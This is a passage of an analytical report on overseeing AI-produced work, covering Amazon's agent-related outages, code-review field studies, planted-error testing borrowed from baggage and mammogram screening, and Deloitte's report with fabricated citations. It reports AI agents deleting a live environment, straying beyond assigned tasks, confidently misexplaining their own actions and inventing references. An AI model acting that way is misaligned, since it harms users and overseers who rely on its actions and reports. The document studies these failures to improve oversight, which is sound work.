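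Other organisations base approval requirements on the harm a change could cause. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* recommends senior review for AI-assisted changes that affect revenue, compliance or customers' experience. At the AI company Anthropic, the team behind the coding agent Claude Code combines automated checks and AI reviews with human approval that depends on a change's risk, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026). Basing approval on risk saves time on trivial changes, but someone has to classify the risk correctly first, and a short change, such as one line in an access rule, can do more damage than a much longer one.

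The approver usually sees a pull request with the changed lines, a description and the test results. When an agent acts directly on a live system, she needs to see the exact commands it is about to run and a list of everything they will delete or replace. Approval has to come after the agent has made its plan and before it acts. If she approves the task "repair the cost tool" and the agent later decides to delete the environment, she has never approved the deletion.

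Kiro's default authorisation request comes at that moment, but it goes to the developer using the tool, so it doesn't provide a second opinion. A developer who answers such requests all day is also likely to develop approval fatigue.

Requiring senior approval also makes the senior engineer accountable for the release of a change, though the engineer who wrote it remains its author. The company should therefore say in advance what the approval confirms. It could mean that the design is sound, that the author has tested the change, or that any failure will be easy to reverse. Without that agreement, each engineer may rely on the other to find the errors.

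Senior approval adds work for the people with the least time to spare. Suppose a team has two senior engineers and ten junior or mid-level ones, and each of the ten submits four AI-assisted changes a week. If a careful review takes half an hour, reviews take up 20 senior hours a week, a quarter of the two seniors' time. If AI tools double the number of changes, reviews take up half. If one of the seniors then leaves, the other has 40 hours of review in a 40-hour week, and the team has reached oversight saturation. The half-hour is an assumption, and field studies of code review give a better idea of the real load.

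Amazon laid off about 14,000 corporate employees in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* objects that extra sign-offs would add to the workload of a much smaller staff. The objection is reasonable, although the reports don't show how many of those laid off were engineers senior enough to approve changes.

### Controls that need no extra reader

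Some controls limit the damage a change can do, so that less depends on somebody spotting the fault beforehand.

Narrower permissions are the simplest safeguard. An agent investigating a fault may need to read logs and settings, but it rarely needs the right to delete a live environment. The company can give the agent its own account with fewer rights than the engineer's, and require a separate, temporary permission for anything destructive. However, somebody has to keep these rights up to date. If they are too narrow, engineers will lose time asking for exceptions and may grant broad access to avoid the trouble.

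In a staged release, a company gives a change to a small share of users first and extends it to the rest only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose 600,000 people visit a shop's website every hour. A fault that blocks every checkout for six hours affects 3.6 million visits. If the company releases the change to 1% of visitors and detects the fault within ten minutes, the fault affects about 1,000 visits.

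Automatic rollback removes the wait for a person to respond. A monitoring program tracks a figure, such as the share of checkouts that fail, and restores the previous version when the figure passes a limit. This works only for faults that affect the figure. If a change makes every price slightly too low, checkouts will still succeed. Restoring old code also doesn't bring back data that the new code has deleted.

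Permission limits transfer easily to other office work, since a firm can let an agent read its supplier database without letting it change any records. The other two transfer less well. A firm could send an agent's report to one department before the rest, but it can't automatically reverse a decision a committee made after reading the report.

### Which control would have stopped each incident

The public descriptions are thin, so the following judgements are tentative. They also assume that each control worked as intended.

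| Incident | Second approver | Narrower permissions | Staged release with automatic rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost Explorer, December 2025 | Probably, if shown the deletion | Yes | Probably not |
| Retail incident after outdated wiki advice | Only if the approver knew better | Possibly | Would probably have limited it |
| Six-hour retail failure, 5 March 2026 | Unclear | Probably not | Would probably have limited it |

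Going by Amazon's explanation, the Cost Explorer outage was a permissions problem. If the role had not allowed anyone to delete the environment, neither Kiro nor the engineer could have done so. A colleague reviewing the change would probably have questioned deleting part of a live service, but that depends on her attention, whereas a permission limit works even when people are tired. Releasing a change to a few users first doesn't help when the change deletes the environment that all users share. A saved copy of the environment might have shortened the 13-hour outage. AWS keeps its regions separate, which confined the damage to one of them.

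The six-hour failure followed a code deployment, and staged release and rollback are meant to contain failures of this kind. Amazon may well have had both in place, but if so, it has not published an explanation of why they didn't limit the failure. A senior reviewer might have found the fault, but nothing public shows whether it was visible in the code. The accounts of the Amazon Q Developer event and the remaining retail incidents contain too little detail for any judgement.

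The reported sign-off rule suits the wiki incident least. The engineer would have had to declare that he had taken advice from an AI tool, and his approver might have consulted the same outdated page. Wharton suggests forcing agents to cite up-to-date sources, which would at least let a reader see the page's age. Tighter limits on how far one team's change could spread would have reduced the damage, as Amazon's account implies, but the wrong page would still have been there for the next engineer or agent to use. Amazon says that it has addressed the issue and updated its internal guidance, but not whether anyone corrected the wiki.

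## How developers review code written by AI: two field studies

Amazon's reported sign-off rule would have depended on senior engineers reading what they approved. Two studies from 2026 give evidence of how closely developers read AI-written code. One measures more than two years of code review at one company, and the other draws on interviews about how developers check an agent's work. Software suits this kind of research because programmers' tools keep a dated record of every change, comment and approval.

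### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal of doubling their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The company would measure progress in merged pull requests per engineer per month. Merging a pull request means adding the proposed change to the main copy of the program, and at this company merged changes go live automatically. A revert is a new pull request that undoes an earlier one.

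*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in the first four months of 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. By then about 90% of pull requests carried the company's "created by AI" label.

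Developers can meet such a target by splitting the same work into smaller pull requests, but here the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. The increase may partly reflect wordier code, and He and colleagues could not measure how useful the extra lines were.

To separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed at the company, the researchers used a staggered difference-in-differences design, which relies on developers having adopted AI tools in different months. They compared each of 451 adopters with the same person's earlier output, and used 113 colleagues who never adopted the tools to estimate what would have happened anyway. Suppose an adopter goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 while the non-adopters go from 20 to 22. Her output is 1.5 times what it was and theirs is 1.1 times, so the estimated effect of AI is 1.5 ÷ 1.1, a gain of about 36%.

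By this method, AI use accounts for a 1.46-fold rise in a developer's output by April 2026, after adjusting for company-wide monthly changes. Most of the gain came as developers used the tools more. This part is less certain because producing more code with AI also adds to a developer's AI use. Estimates of the average effect of adoption alone range from 14% to 45% across five statistical methods, and the two lowest are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

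He and colleagues call their result an "upper envelope", meaning close to the most a company could expect and well above what is typical. The company was young, keen on AI and set no limit on spending on AI tools. Its Claude Code bill rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month. Adoption raised output by 44% in projects begun in 2022 or later, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. A bank with thirty-year-old systems should therefore expect a smaller gain. It could still have as much trouble reviewing the code, since the upper envelope applies only to output.

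### Who read the extra code

The number of pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The company coped mainly by having AI tools review the code. The share of pull requests with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%. Reviews with a written comment fell from about 39% of pull requests to 21%. Silent approvals, which have no written comment, stayed at around half.

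Applying these shares to the growth in volume gives a rough count of what happened to the additional code:

| What human reviewers did | Per 100 pull requests before | Per 310 pull requests after |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers as a group commented on more pull requests than before. But of the 210 additional pull requests, only 26 received a written comment, while 96 were approved without comment and 88 received no human review. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

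Approving a change without comment isn't necessarily careless, because a good change may need none. The records show when a reviewer approved a change but not how long she spent reading it, so they can't replace the half-hour assumed in the Amazon example with a measured time. They also don't show which errors she would have caught. To measure that, someone has to plant known errors in the changes she reviews and count the ones she finds.

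Pull requests with the AI label also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the merge than unlabelled ones of similar size by the same author in the same month. They drew about 9% more comments but no additional rounds of revision. He and colleagues attribute the delay to a shortage of reviewers. But a shortage alone should slow all changes equally, so reviewers may also find AI-written code harder to judge. Another possibility, which the researchers acknowledge, is that the labelled changes were more complex.

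Across the company, waiting times rose during 2025 and fell in early 2026, but they stayed above their earlier level for changes that a person reviewed with comments. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of these changes took at least 63 hours from the first saved edit to the merge. That figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The overall average improved because people reviewed fewer changes with comments.

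### Why a flat revert rate is weak evidence of quality

He and colleagues report that the merge rate was almost flat, so the extra changes were merged at about the usual rate, but this doesn't show that they were sound. They also report that the revert rate, the share of all pull requests that are themselves reverts, was flat or slightly lower.

Even if the revert rate stays the same, the number of reverts rises as developers submit more pull requests. If two in every 100 pull requests were reverts before the surge, the same rate would produce about six in 310. Customers notice how often the software fails, regardless of how many changes developers make.

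A revert also happens only after somebody notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo it. A company whose staff read less of the code may find fewer faults, which would lower its revert rate. Developers repair many faults with a further change instead of a revert. At the level of AI use reached in April 2026, bug fixes per developer had grown an estimated 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The new code may have had more bugs, or AI may have made old bugs easier to fix.

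The researchers tested the first possibility by checking what developers did in the week after their changes were merged. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same project after an AI-labelled change than after other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, which suggests that they were simply busier. This result is mildly reassuring, but the test can't detect repairs by a colleague, faults that take months to appear, or working code that nobody will be able to maintain. He and colleagues therefore claim only that quality did not collapse.

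The same caution applies to other kinds of AI-produced work. If a firm has withdrawn none of its agent-written reports this year, the reports may be sound, or nobody may be checking them for errors.

### What developers do before, during and after a task

The company's records cannot show how a reviewer decides to approve a change. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers about this by video, for about an hour each, in July and August 2025, then sorted the answers into themes. All 17 used agents for work at least once a week, 12 of them daily, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, because confidentiality agreements discouraged people at other companies from taking part.

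A sample like this can show which habits exist among experienced users in a well-funded company, but not how common they are elsewhere. The interviews also rely on what people remember and are willing to admit. Because the interviewers asked what happened before, during and after a task, that sequence comes partly from their questions.

Developers do much of their oversight before the agent starts work. Some maintain a file of standing instructions that explains the project to the agent. One developer called this file "the most important asset". Some also list things the agent must never delete, while others keep the default settings. Many then plan the task with the agent. They question its proposed design, divide the work into pieces they can test separately, and sometimes write the few crucial lines themselves. This leaves them less to read later, because a small change to one file is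 easier to check than a large change to twenty.

The developers rarely watched the agent while it worked. Most never looked at its reasoning unless something prompted them to, and the rest skimmed it. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. One developer found that after 30 to 60 minutes an agent would start doing things it wasn't asked to do. Correcting it midway often failed, so developers stopped the agent, rewrote the instruction and started again. These habits don't suit "human on the loop" oversight, which relies on somebody watching the process. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that the developers could do without watching because they gave their agents small tasks. Not watching would be riskier with longer tasks.

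Developers described in the most detail how they review code after the AI finishes a task. They compare the new files with the old ones, run tests, or ask another AI model to judge the code. How closely they read depends on how the code will be used. One developer, who contributes to a larger system, reads and approves every line because colleagues make decisions based on how that code works. Another lets the agent "run wild" on demonstration programs whose design doesn't matter. This is much like the risk-based approach that some companies use for approval gates, except that each developer decides alone what counts as risky.

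### Rules of thumb that save reading

Few developers read everything closely. Dhanorkar and colleagues identify four assumptions that let them read less:

| Assumption | What the developer checks | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The agent followed its plan | The plan | The agent departed from the plan without reporting it |
| Code that passes its tests is correct | The test results | The tests omit a case or contain the same mistake |
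| A quick look will reveal problems | Summaries, diagrams and names of functions | The error leaves all of these looking normal |
| In an unfamiliar field, the agent is probably right | Whether the code looks plausible, or whether a second agent agrees | The developer can't recognise the error, or both agents make it |

The researchers reasonably regard these as necessary compromises, because nobody can follow everything an agent does. However, the interviews do not measure how many errors developers miss because of each assumption.

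Trusting the agent in an unfamiliar field is the most worrying of these habits, because developers check least effectively where they know least. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the code "looked legit". A review log would record this as a complete review. Another developer gives the same instruction to two agents and trusts the result more if they agree. This helps when the agents make unrelated mistakes, but not when both have relied on the same outdated page.

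Developers also reported difficulties that no shortcut removes. They understand code less well when they haven't written it, and one spent a long time changing a font size. After each correction they feel obliged to review all the code again, because the agent may have changed unrelated parts, much as the models did in the DELEGATE-52 experiment. Writing instructions is also hard, because developers can't predict how much they have to spell out. A colleague would assume that a program has to be secure, but an agent may need to be told. Agents also explain their own actions wrongly, about 10% of the time by one developer's estimate, and sound very confident when they do.

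### Which habits transfer to reports and spreadsheets

The preparatory habits can also be used outside programming. In the purchasing example, the firm could keep a page of standing instructions that defines a purchase and excludes refunds. The analyst could ask to see the planned database query before the agent runs it. The query might be only ten lines long, and she could spot the refund error in it. She could also approve the tables before the agent bases recommendations on them. She would still need evidence that the agent ran the query she approved, such as a log from the database itself.

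Programmers' testing methods apply only partly to office work. A programmer's tests run the code on cases with known answers and can be rerun within seconds after every change, which makes repeated corrections practical. A spreadsheet can have similar tests. An analyst could enter five invoices and one refund, work out the correct total by hand, and check that the formulas produce it each time somebody edits the file.

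Skimming is more dangerous with reports than with code, because a programmer may have tests that catch some of what she misses, and the reader of a report usually doesn't. A report's figures can be checked against their sources, but no program can test whether the report is right to recommend, for example, dropping a supplier. Somebody has to read the argument for that recommendation, and reread it whenever the AI agent revises it.

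Even for code, tests are reliable only if whoever writes them understands what the code should do. An agent that counts refunds as purchases may write a test that expects the inflated total, and its code will pass. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that people could stop reading the code if they took full responsibility for the tests. They would then have to review the tests as carefully as they had reviewed the code.

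### Whether review explains the gap between code and releases

If human review is the scarce resource, much of the additional code should get stuck before it reaches users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a pattern consistent with this in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier.

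The researchers estimate that developers who adopted every generation of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits. A commit is a saved set of related edits. But these developers worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, which are numbered versions of a program. As multiples of what they would otherwise have produced, the results were:

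- 17.3 times as many lines of code
- 3.9 times as many files changed
- 2.8 times as many commits
- 2.5 times as many pull requests
- 1.5 times as many projects
- 1.3 times as many releases

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a "weak-link" model, in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with further effort, much of it human. If AI multiplies the earlier output by *A* and the later effort stays the same, the next stage grows by a factor of

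*G* = [*θA*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

*θ* is the weight of the earlier output, and *σ* measures how easily that output can replace later effort. The researchers estimate *σ* at 0.25, which means the earlier output is a poor substitute for later effort. If *θ* is set to 0.5 for illustration, doubling the code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%.

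The model describes the gap well, but it doesn't establish that review causes it, because the later effort also includes design and coordination. The model also treats AI output that nobody has reviewed as worthless, except where AI has fully automated a stage. At the company He and colleagues studied, about a third of pull requests had no human review, and most of the company's pull requests were merged and went live.

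The sharpest drop, from 17.3 times as many lines to 3.9 times as many files, occurs before anyone opens a pull request, so a colleague's review can't have caused it. Review comes between pull requests and releases, but the measures on either side count different things. A developer whose colleagues approved every change within a minute might still work on the same two projects. Releases are also a poor measure of quantity, because Demirer and colleagues record only whether a release took place. If a team publishes once a month and puts three times as many changes into each version, its commits triple but its releases don't increase.

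Other explanations also fit. AI makes it easy to start programs that their developers never intend to finish. Deciding what to build and finding people who want it may take as long as before. In data from four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps overall but no increase in the total use of apps in the three months after release, which supports the point about finding users. A shortage of reviewers can't directly explain why customers ignore apps that have already been released, though weak review might have made some of those apps worse. The researchers suggest that the new apps may be of low quality or that users may need time to discover them.

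The company with the doubling target is further evidence that scarce review doesn't always hold code back. When months in which an engineer produced nothing are included, pull requests per engineer grew 2.42 times and merged ones 2.31 times, so merges nearly kept pace. The company had accepted thinner human review instead of a longer queue. Release counts can reveal a queue, but they don't measure how carefully people read the code.

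Comparing team projects with single-developer projects would help to separate the explanations. Nobody else reviews the code in a single-developer project, so if commits outgrow releases by as much there, waiting for a colleague's approval is not the main cause. In team projects, a shortage of reviewers should also leave a growing number of finished pull requests waiting for a first response.

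## Testing reviewers with planted errors: the example of baggage screening

The code-review records that He and colleagues analysed show who approved each change, but not which faults the approver overlooked. To measure that, an organisation has to know in advance where some of the errors are, which it can do by planting them. Airports plant images of weapons in the X-rays security staff inspect, because real weapons turn up so seldom that a screener could work for years without learning how many she would miss.

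### Why people miss rare errors

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it rarely appears. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) reported this effect in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, a laboratory study in which volunteers looked for tools among other objects in cluttered pictures that imitated X-rays. According to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

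WBUR (2011) retold an example that Wolfe used in a talk. When 20 of 40 bags contain a gun or knife, a typical volunteer misses about four of the weapons. If the same 20 bags are among 1,000, the volunteer misses eight or nine.

This seems to happen largely because, when targets are rare, people become less willing to call a doubtful object a target and stop searching sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes eye-tracking evidence that they also look at fewer objects in each image. A newer explanation, in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, is that people's attention drifts from the task when they seldom find anything.

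Experts show the same effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms to the normal work of a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months. Fifty of them showed cancer. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where they knew they were taking part in a study, and missed only 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers that the service had missed were found by all six.

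Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer. But low motivation is unlikely to explain the difference in performance, because the radiologists did worse when they believed real patients depended on them.

Reviewers can miss a rare kind of error even when errors are common overall. In a search game with 78 illegal items, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A reviewer who corrects clumsy wording in every AI-written report may therefore overlook the one report a year that cites an invented court judgment.

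These experiments used pictures. Reading a report is a different task, because finding an error in an argument takes more than looking in the right place. The effect probably extends to documents, since people also get impatient and lose attention when they read, but its size there is uncertain.

If the laboratory rates did apply, a more accurate AI system would still leave the firm better off. If half of 1,000 documents are faulty and reviewers miss 7% of the faulty ones, 35 get through. If 1% are faulty and reviewers miss 30% of them, three get through. However, reviewers would be about four times as likely to miss each faulty document, so a firm that has come to rely on them would have less reason to.

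### Threat image projection

The airport method is called threat image projection. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, and the screener sees the combined picture. The software has to place the weapon at a believable position and angle, and match its colours and edges to those of the bag.

The screener decides, as with any other bag, whether it contains a threat. If she reports the planted weapon, she immediately sees a message that it was a test. The system records her answers and calculates her hit rate, the share of planted weapons she detects. Many countries require airports to use such a system. Under EU rules, a screener whose hit rate falls below a minimum must take further training and pass an image test before she resumes work.

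Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, examined the system at one European airport, where the average hit rate was 88%. They asked 51 screeners to rate the realism of a sample of 600 planted images. By these ratings, 34% of the airport's planted images were unrealistic. Some weapons seemed to pass through another object or float at an odd angle. Others lay where no attacker would put them, such as a gun on top of a small purse.

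Most of the images that screeners judged unrealistic showed loose items in a tray. They judged 65% of the tray images unrealistic, compared with 8% of the images in which the weapon was in a bag. Objects overlap in a packed bag, which makes it hard to tell which is on top, so an inserted weapon looks less out of place.

Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the hit rate probably overstates how many real weapons screeners would detect, because unrealistic images should be easier to spot. They still consider it useful for comparing screeners, since those who do well on planted images also do better in a separate certification test. A manager can therefore use hit rates to see who needs training, but cannot promise from the 88% figure that screeners would stop 88 of 100 real weapons. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate of up to 95% for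 baggage screeners. The two figures come from different settings, but the gap between them is a reason to check how hard a test was before relying on its score.

### Whether planting errors improves detection

Planted targets might also keep reviewers alert by making targets more common. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested this with students who searched for a letter T among similar-looking Ls. One in ten of the real displays contained a T, and the students received no feedback on them. When the researchers mixed 50 extra displays that all contained a T and were followed by feedback into the 250 real ones, the students found more of the Ts in the real displays.

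The improvement depended on what the researchers planted. In a second experiment, the students searched for either a T or an O. When every planted target was a T, they became no better at finding an O. In a third experiment, the researchers tracked the students' eyes while they searched for both letters. One letter made up 80% of the planted targets. Planting raised the detection rate from 68.0% to 75.6%. The students looked first at items that resembled the letter planted more often, but didn't examine more items in each display.

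If an office plants only wrong totals, its reviewers may therefore get better at finding wrong totals but not fabricated citations. Similarly, in an earlier baggage experiment by Wolfe's group, including a water bottle in 44% of the images did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1%.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) compared planting targets in images with adding a second reader. In one arrangement, two people searched each image separately and a third settled their disagreements, as at a screening service in Victoria, Australia. In the other, only one person searched each image, and the effort saved went into searching extra images with planted targets. These extra images raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%.

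Chen and Howe had hoped to show that planting targets was better. In the more realistic of their two experiments, planting led people to report more of the real targets, but also more targets that weren't there. People became more willing to report a target, but not clearly better at recognising one. In the other experiment, people took an average of 22.8 seconds to decide that an image contained no target when targets were planted, and 13.5 seconds when they weren't. Chen and Howe decided against recommending a clinical trial.

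The participants were students and other non-experts, so trained reviewers may behave differently. The results still point to two drawbacks that an office should measure. Reviewers who expect planted errors may read more slowly, and colleagues will have to investigate any correct passages they flag. A test should include sound documents as well as faulty ones, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted error.

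### Estimating how many errors reviewers missed

Planted errors also let an organisation estimate how many real errors nobody found. Software engineers call this error seeding, and ecologists use the same arithmetic to estimate the number of fish in a lake from the share of tagged fish in a catch.

Suppose that a firm plants *S* errors, and that its reviewers find *s* of them as well as *r* real errors. Their catch rate for planted errors is *s*/*S*. If they catch real errors at the same rate, then *r* is that same fraction of the real total, which gives:

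real total ≈ *r* × *S* / *s*

For example, a firm plants 40 errors in a month's AI-written reports. Reviewers find 30 of them, along with 60 real errors. The estimated total of real errors is 60 × 40 / 30 = 80, so the reviewers missed about 20 real errors.

The result is less precise than it looks because 40 planted errors is a small sample. Catching 30 of 40 is consistent with a true catch rate anywhere from about 60% to 86%, so the real total could be between roughly 70 and 100, and the number missed between 10 and 40.

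A larger problem is the assumption that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. The formula gives the same answer whether or not this is true:

| True catch rate for real errors | Real errors in the reports | Real errors missed | Formula's estimate of errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 67 | 7 | 20 |
| 75% | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| 50% | 120 | 60 | 20 |

If the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones, as with the gun on the purse, the firm will overestimate how well its reviewers catch real errors. In the last row, reviewers missed three times as many errors as the formula estimates. Whoever plants the errors is likely to choose obvious ones, such as a misspelt name or a total that doesn't add up, because these are quick to invent. An inflated figure that agrees with every other figure in the report takes much more work to create.

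Some kinds of error are also harder to catch than others, so it helps to estimate each kind separately. Suppose the 40 planted errors are 20 wrong totals, of which reviewers catch 19, and 20 citations to real sources that don't support the claim, of which they catch 11. The 60 real errors they find are 20 wrong totals and 40 bad citations. The estimates are then 20 × 20 / 19, or about 21 wrong totals, and 40 × 20 / 11, or about 73 bad citations. That makes about 94 real errors, of which the reviewers missed about 34. The combined calculation gave only 20 missed errors because it treated the two kinds as equally common among the real errors.

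Real past mistakes make the best planted errors. Some of the mammograms that Evans and colleagues used had been read as normal by radiologists a year or two before a later screening found the cancer. When someone finds a fault in an AI-written report, a firm can likewise keep the uncorrected version and give it to a reviewer who hasn't seen it. A collection built this way will still lack the faults that nobody has found. It would include the refund error in the purchasing example only after an auditor had recalculated the figures from the invoices.

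### Auditing a random sample

An audit of released work avoids the problem of realism, because the auditor looks for real faults. If she thoroughly checks 300 randomly chosen artefacts and finds no faults, she can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 1%.

If exactly 1% of the artefacts were faulty, each random draw would have a 99% chance of being sound, and the chance of 300 sound draws in a row would be 0.99^300, or 4.9%. A higher fault rate would make a clean sample even less likely. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives nearly the same limit.

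| Artefacts checked, all sound | Fault rate is probably below | Time at 12 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 4 hours |
| 60 | 5% | 12 hours |
| 100 | 3% | 20 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 60 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 200 hours |

An auditor who finds nothing wrong in 20 reports has therefore learned little. Even the 300-report audit, which takes seven and a half working days, doesn't show that the work is free of faults. If the firm released 10,000 artefacts that year, as many as 100 could still be faulty.

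The calculation is also valid only if the reports are selected at random and the auditor recognises every fault in them. If managers choose which reports she sees, the limit is meaningless. If she catches only three faults in four, a clean sample of 300 puts the rate below about 1.3% instead of 1%. Twelve minutes may be enough to read a report but not to recalculate it from the invoices, so a thorough audit could take several times as long as the time given in the table.

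An audit can also reveal whether planted errors were too easy. In the example above, the formula gave an estimate of 20 missed errors. If an auditor rechecks a random fifth of the reviewed reports, she should find about four missed errors. If she finds 12, the reviewers probably missed about 60, and the firm needs harder planted errors.

### Testing people who check AI output

Reviewers of AI output have many items to check in little time, and their approach affects how useful their checking is. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues observed this in workshops with psychologists and computer scientists, described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025). They gave each participant a sample solution and 82 test answers graded by an AI model, and allowed 20 minutes to find grading errors, which is less than 15 seconds per answer.

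Participants often tried to check every answer, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to work out where the AI was weak and look there for points it had wrongly awarded, or to concentrate on borderline grades. The findings are qualitative and describe participants' experiences, so they don't establish which approach catches the most errors. Looking only where the AI is known to be weak also risks missing unexpected faults.

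A planted-error test could compare such approaches and also test the common advice to make a judgement before looking at the AI's answer. In the purchasing example, one group of analysts would write down a rough estimate of supplier spending before opening each report, and another would open it immediately. Both groups would review the same mixture of sound and faulty reports, and the firm would count the errors caught, the false alarms and the minutes spent.

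Such a test has to be fairly large. If the first group caught 32 of 40 planted errors and the second caught 26, the difference could easily be due to chance. Even if the true catch rates were 80% and 65%, as those results suggest, each group would need to review about 135 planted errors for the firm to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. A small firm could reach that number only by testing over many months or pooling results with other firms.

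The firm could use the same method to replace the assumed catch rates in the capacity example with measured ones. If reviewers caught 80% of serious errors when they spent 12 minutes on one of the firm's reports and 70% when they spent 4 minutes, skimming every report would be much better.

Even a high catch rate reflects only part of how well oversight works. Gaube and colleagues point out that effective error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is, and how well the available interventions work. Planted errors test the first two together. They don't show whether the firm corrects a report after an analyst flags it, or whether a manager overrules the analyst to meet a deadline.

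### Keeping planted errors out of real work

An airport can show screeners a fake image of a gun without putting a gun in anybody's luggage. A planted error in a report is more dangerous, because the report looks like any other and somebody may act on it. If reviewers catch 30 of 40 planted errors, the other ten will reach clients unless the organisation takes further precautions.

Evans and colleagues had to prevent a similar accident. They gave the inserted mammograms made-up patient names and ID numbers, and blocked any official interpretation of them. A radiologist who tried to enter a final abnormal report then learned that the case was a test.

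An office can plant the error in a copy and keep the unaltered original where the reviewer won't see it. Someone outside the review team keeps a list of the copies, and the release system blocks any file on that list. After the review, the office applies any genuine corrections to the original and sends it out instead of the copy. The test delays the original, so urgent documents are a poor choice.

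The copies also need to be stored where the firm's AI agents can't open them. An agent searching shared folders for last quarter's figures could find a faulty copy and use it in a new report, and the list wouldn't show that the new report was faulty. Using invented suppliers in the prepared cases reduces this risk, though reviewers who know the real suppliers may recognise the cases as tests.

### Fairness to the people tested

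Staff may feel that planted errors are a trap, especially if they learn of the practice from a disciplinary letter. A firm can announce that it plants errors, explain how it will use the results, and keep only the location of each error secret. The radiologists in the hospital study had all given written consent, and none reported recognising an inserted case. Chen and Howe also told their participants about the planted targets, because a hospital could not deceive its radiologists.

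The announcement may make reviewers more careful. This is welcome if the planting continues, but a short campaign would then make ordinary work look better than it is. The frequency of planting matters for the same reason. Evans and colleagues added cases so slowly that cancers rose only from about 0.3% to 1% of the workload, which kept conditions close to normal. Becker and colleagues planted one display in six, which is better suited to raising alertness than to measuring usual performance.

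Scores for individual reviewers need particular caution. Each radiologist saw only about eight of the 100 inserted cases, and Evans and colleagues treated the whole service as a single reader. If every reviewer in an office catches 75% of errors on average and each receives eight planted ones, about one reviewer in nine will catch half or fewer by chance, so a manager who ranks staff on such scores will penalise some of them unfairly.

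Low scores across a whole team are more informative, and may reflect the workload more than the people. Even a conscientious reviewer may catch few planted errors if she has four minutes per document. Before sending her for training, the firm can give her a similar test with 12 minutes per document and see whether her score improves.

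## A consultancy report with invented references: Deloitte in Australia

In August 2025 a law academic found fabricated citations in a report that the Australian government had already published. The consultancy Deloitte had charged the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations about A$440,000 to write it. Deloitte later acknowledged that its staff had used AI to complete the citations, and it repaid less than a quarter of the price. The case is unusually well documented because two departments have released letters and emails about it under freedom-of-information law.

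### The report and its false references

The department hired Deloitte in December 2024 to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, an IT system that automatically penalises welfare recipients who don't meet the conditions of their payments. Deloitte had to compare the system's code with the law and government policy. The 237-page final report is dated 4 July 2025. Associated Press' *Deloitte to partially refund Australian govt for AI errors in report* (2025) dates its publication to July, while *Deloitte will refund Australian government for AI hallucination-filled report* dates it to August.

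The result mattered to many people. ACOSS, a welfare organisation, said in its statement *Remove payment suspensions now after damning Deloitte report* that Deloitte could give no assurance that the system operated lawfully. The Australian Greens reported in *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025) that the system had suspended payments nearly 350,000 times in the first quarter of 2025.

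Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that some of the works cited in the report's footnotes did not exist, and alerted the media. Six footnotes cited page numbers from a nonexistent 2021 book about justice in the welfare state, which they attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford. Rudge works in that field, so he was better placed to notice than a general reader.

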